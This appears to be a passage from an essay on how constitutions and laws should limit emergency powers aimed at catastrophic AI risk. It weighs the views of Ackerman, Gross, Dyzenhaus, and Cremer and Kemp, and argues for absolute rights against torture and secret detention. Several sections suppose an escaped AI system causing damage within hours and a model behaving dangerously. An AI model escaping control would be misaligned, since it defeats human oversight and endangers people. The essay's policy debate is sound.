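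The second problem is that ordinary laws can also make emergency powers permanent. If a majority can make the scans permanent in April, the president does not need to win 60 per cent of the votes in May. The escalator might then encourage governments to make emergency powers permanent, as France did when its emergency ended. A constitution could require the same share of votes for any law that duplicates an emergency power while the emergency lasts. It would also be better for legislators to vote on each measure separately, because a justified search for the copies should not keep innocent engineers in detention.

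### When hours matter

An escaped AI system could do its damage in an afternoon, which is a good reason to let officials act before the required votes and findings, but not to excuse them from seeking approval later. Ackerman's plan gives the executive at least a week to act before it needs approval, and the Cato Institute points out that a governor could still respond within hours under its proposals.

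Letting an official act alone at first is compatible with legislative control only if the legislature can still undo the action or compensate the people it harmed. The power to act alone should therefore cover disconnecting machines and perhaps very brief detention, but not killing. That would still allow most of what an official could usefully do against an escaped system in the first few hours.

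### Breaking the law openly or staying within it

The legal scholar Oren Gross doubts that any law can contain a real emergency. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that if officials stretch the law to permit drastic measures, the stretched law will remain after the danger has passed. He would rather officials broke the law, publicly admitted what they had done and let the public judge them. The public could then re-elect or pardon them, or remove or prosecute them. Gross thinks officials would be careful because they couldn't know in advance how the public would respond.

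Gross's proposal makes Walzer's leader with dirty hands answerable to someone. It also avoids setting a legal precedent, because nobody can cite an admitted crime as legal authority. But Ackerman asks why officials who have made a virtue of lawlessness would stop there, when they could stir up more fear and rule arbitrarily and permanently. He thinks Gross's argument leaves people to choose between oppression that the law has made normal and a "lawless police state".

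The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus rejects the proposal for a different reason. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that a government has authority only when it acts through law, so its emergency powers must also stay within the law. He warns against legal "black holes", where no law protects people, and considers "grey holes" even worse. In a grey hole, detainees receive some legal process, but it is too weak to restrain the government and makes its conduct look respectable. An example would be a tribunal that saw only the evidence the government selected. Dyzenhaus wants judges to demand real justifications, and legislatures to create bodies that can properly examine secret evidence. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004), a reply to Ackerman, similarly criticizes talk of leaving the US Constitution behind in times of peril.

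Dyzenhaus has the better position on measures that legislators can foresee, such as shutdowns, searches, monitoring and detention. Gross's safeguard is especially weak for AI. The public can't judge a secret operation, and people harmed abroad would have no vote on whether to forgive it. Even if every detail became public, an official could claim to have prevented the end of the world, and nobody could check what would have happened otherwise. Gross's proposal makes most sense for an act so unexpected that no law had provided for it. Somebody who broke the law to stop a catastrophe should admit it and face a court, but it would be unwise to rely on this when planning for emergencies.

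### Extinction as an excuse

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, warn that talk of extinction is itself dangerous because it can be used to justify almost anything. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of using emergencies to reassert their authority, and describe existential risk as "the perfect excuse" for it. They also say that elites often panic in disasters, while the general public rarely does.

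Cremer and Kemp's main example is nuclear weapons. Fear of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to build an enormous system of military secrecy. They doubt that the secrecy did much to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but it did weaken democratic control of the armed forces. They also criticise Bostrom for including worldwide surveillance in a list of policy implications drawn from thought experiments. Bostrom attached many qualifications to the idea, but an aspiring autocrat could easily leave them out.

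The organisations most likely to create a catastrophic technology, including AI, are powerful states, military industries and huge technology firms, and these also control the means of surveillance. An emergency authority could therefore end up watching students and hobbyists on behalf of the companies that pose the greatest danger.

Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies through bans and moratoriums, and submit proposed responses to democratic approval, for example through citizens' assemblies. They are surely right to prefer bans on machines to surveillance of people, but democracy may be a weaker safeguard than they think. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September, and the wartime removal of Japanese Americans was popular. A public that already thinks extinction fairly likely may not be a reliable check on measures presented as ways to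 prevent it.

Refusing to create any emergency powers would also be dangerous, because officials with no lawful way to disconnect an escaped system would probably do it unlawfully. Even the Cato Institute accepts that malign uses of AI may in rare cases require emergency powers. Ackerman acknowledges the worry that officials who have such powers will find reasons to use them in moderate crises. A sensible compromise is to give officials the narrow powers over machines and networks that they are likely to need, without adding broad powers over people just in case.

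### Why some rights might be absolute

Threshold deontologists could still want the law to treat some rights as absolute, because the people who decide whether a threshold has been passed are likely to get it wrong. Similarly, a gambler might ask a casino to bar him for life, even if he knows that one future bet would be a good one, because he doesn't trust himself to recognise it.

Suppose officials consider 1,000 proposals to torture or kill an innocent person for humanity's sake, and only one is justified. Even if they approve that one and reject 95 per cent of the others, they will also approve about 50 unjustified proposals. Real officials would probably do worse, since they would be frightened, short of time and dependent on evidence from people with something to gain.

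An advocate of the override argument can reply that if the one justified breach prevents extinction, it is worth 50 terrible mistakes. The arithmetic seems to support this, but the number of mistakes depends on how often such proposals are justified. If only one in a million is, there would be about 50,000 mistakes for that one justified breach. Some of those mistakes could also make extinction more likely. Nobody knows these figures, and officials in an emergency would be especially poor judges of them.

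Absolute rules also affect how people act before an emergency begins. An engineer who notices a model behaving dangerously will be more willing to report it if she knows the government can never secretly detain her or torture her for what she knows. If the rules have an exception for extreme danger, she has the most reason to stay silent when her report matters most. This is a strong argument for absolute rights to see a judge and to be free from torture and secret detention.

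Even under an absolute legal rule, an official who was certain that everyone would otherwise die could break the law and accept the punishment, so the rule doesn't guarantee disaster. The threat of prison would deter an official who merely found torture convenient far more than one who was trying to prevent extinction. The rule would therefore deter cynical abuse much better than an exception that officials could invoke without being punished. Neither would stop a fanatic who was sincerely mistaken, but the exception would also give him legal permission.
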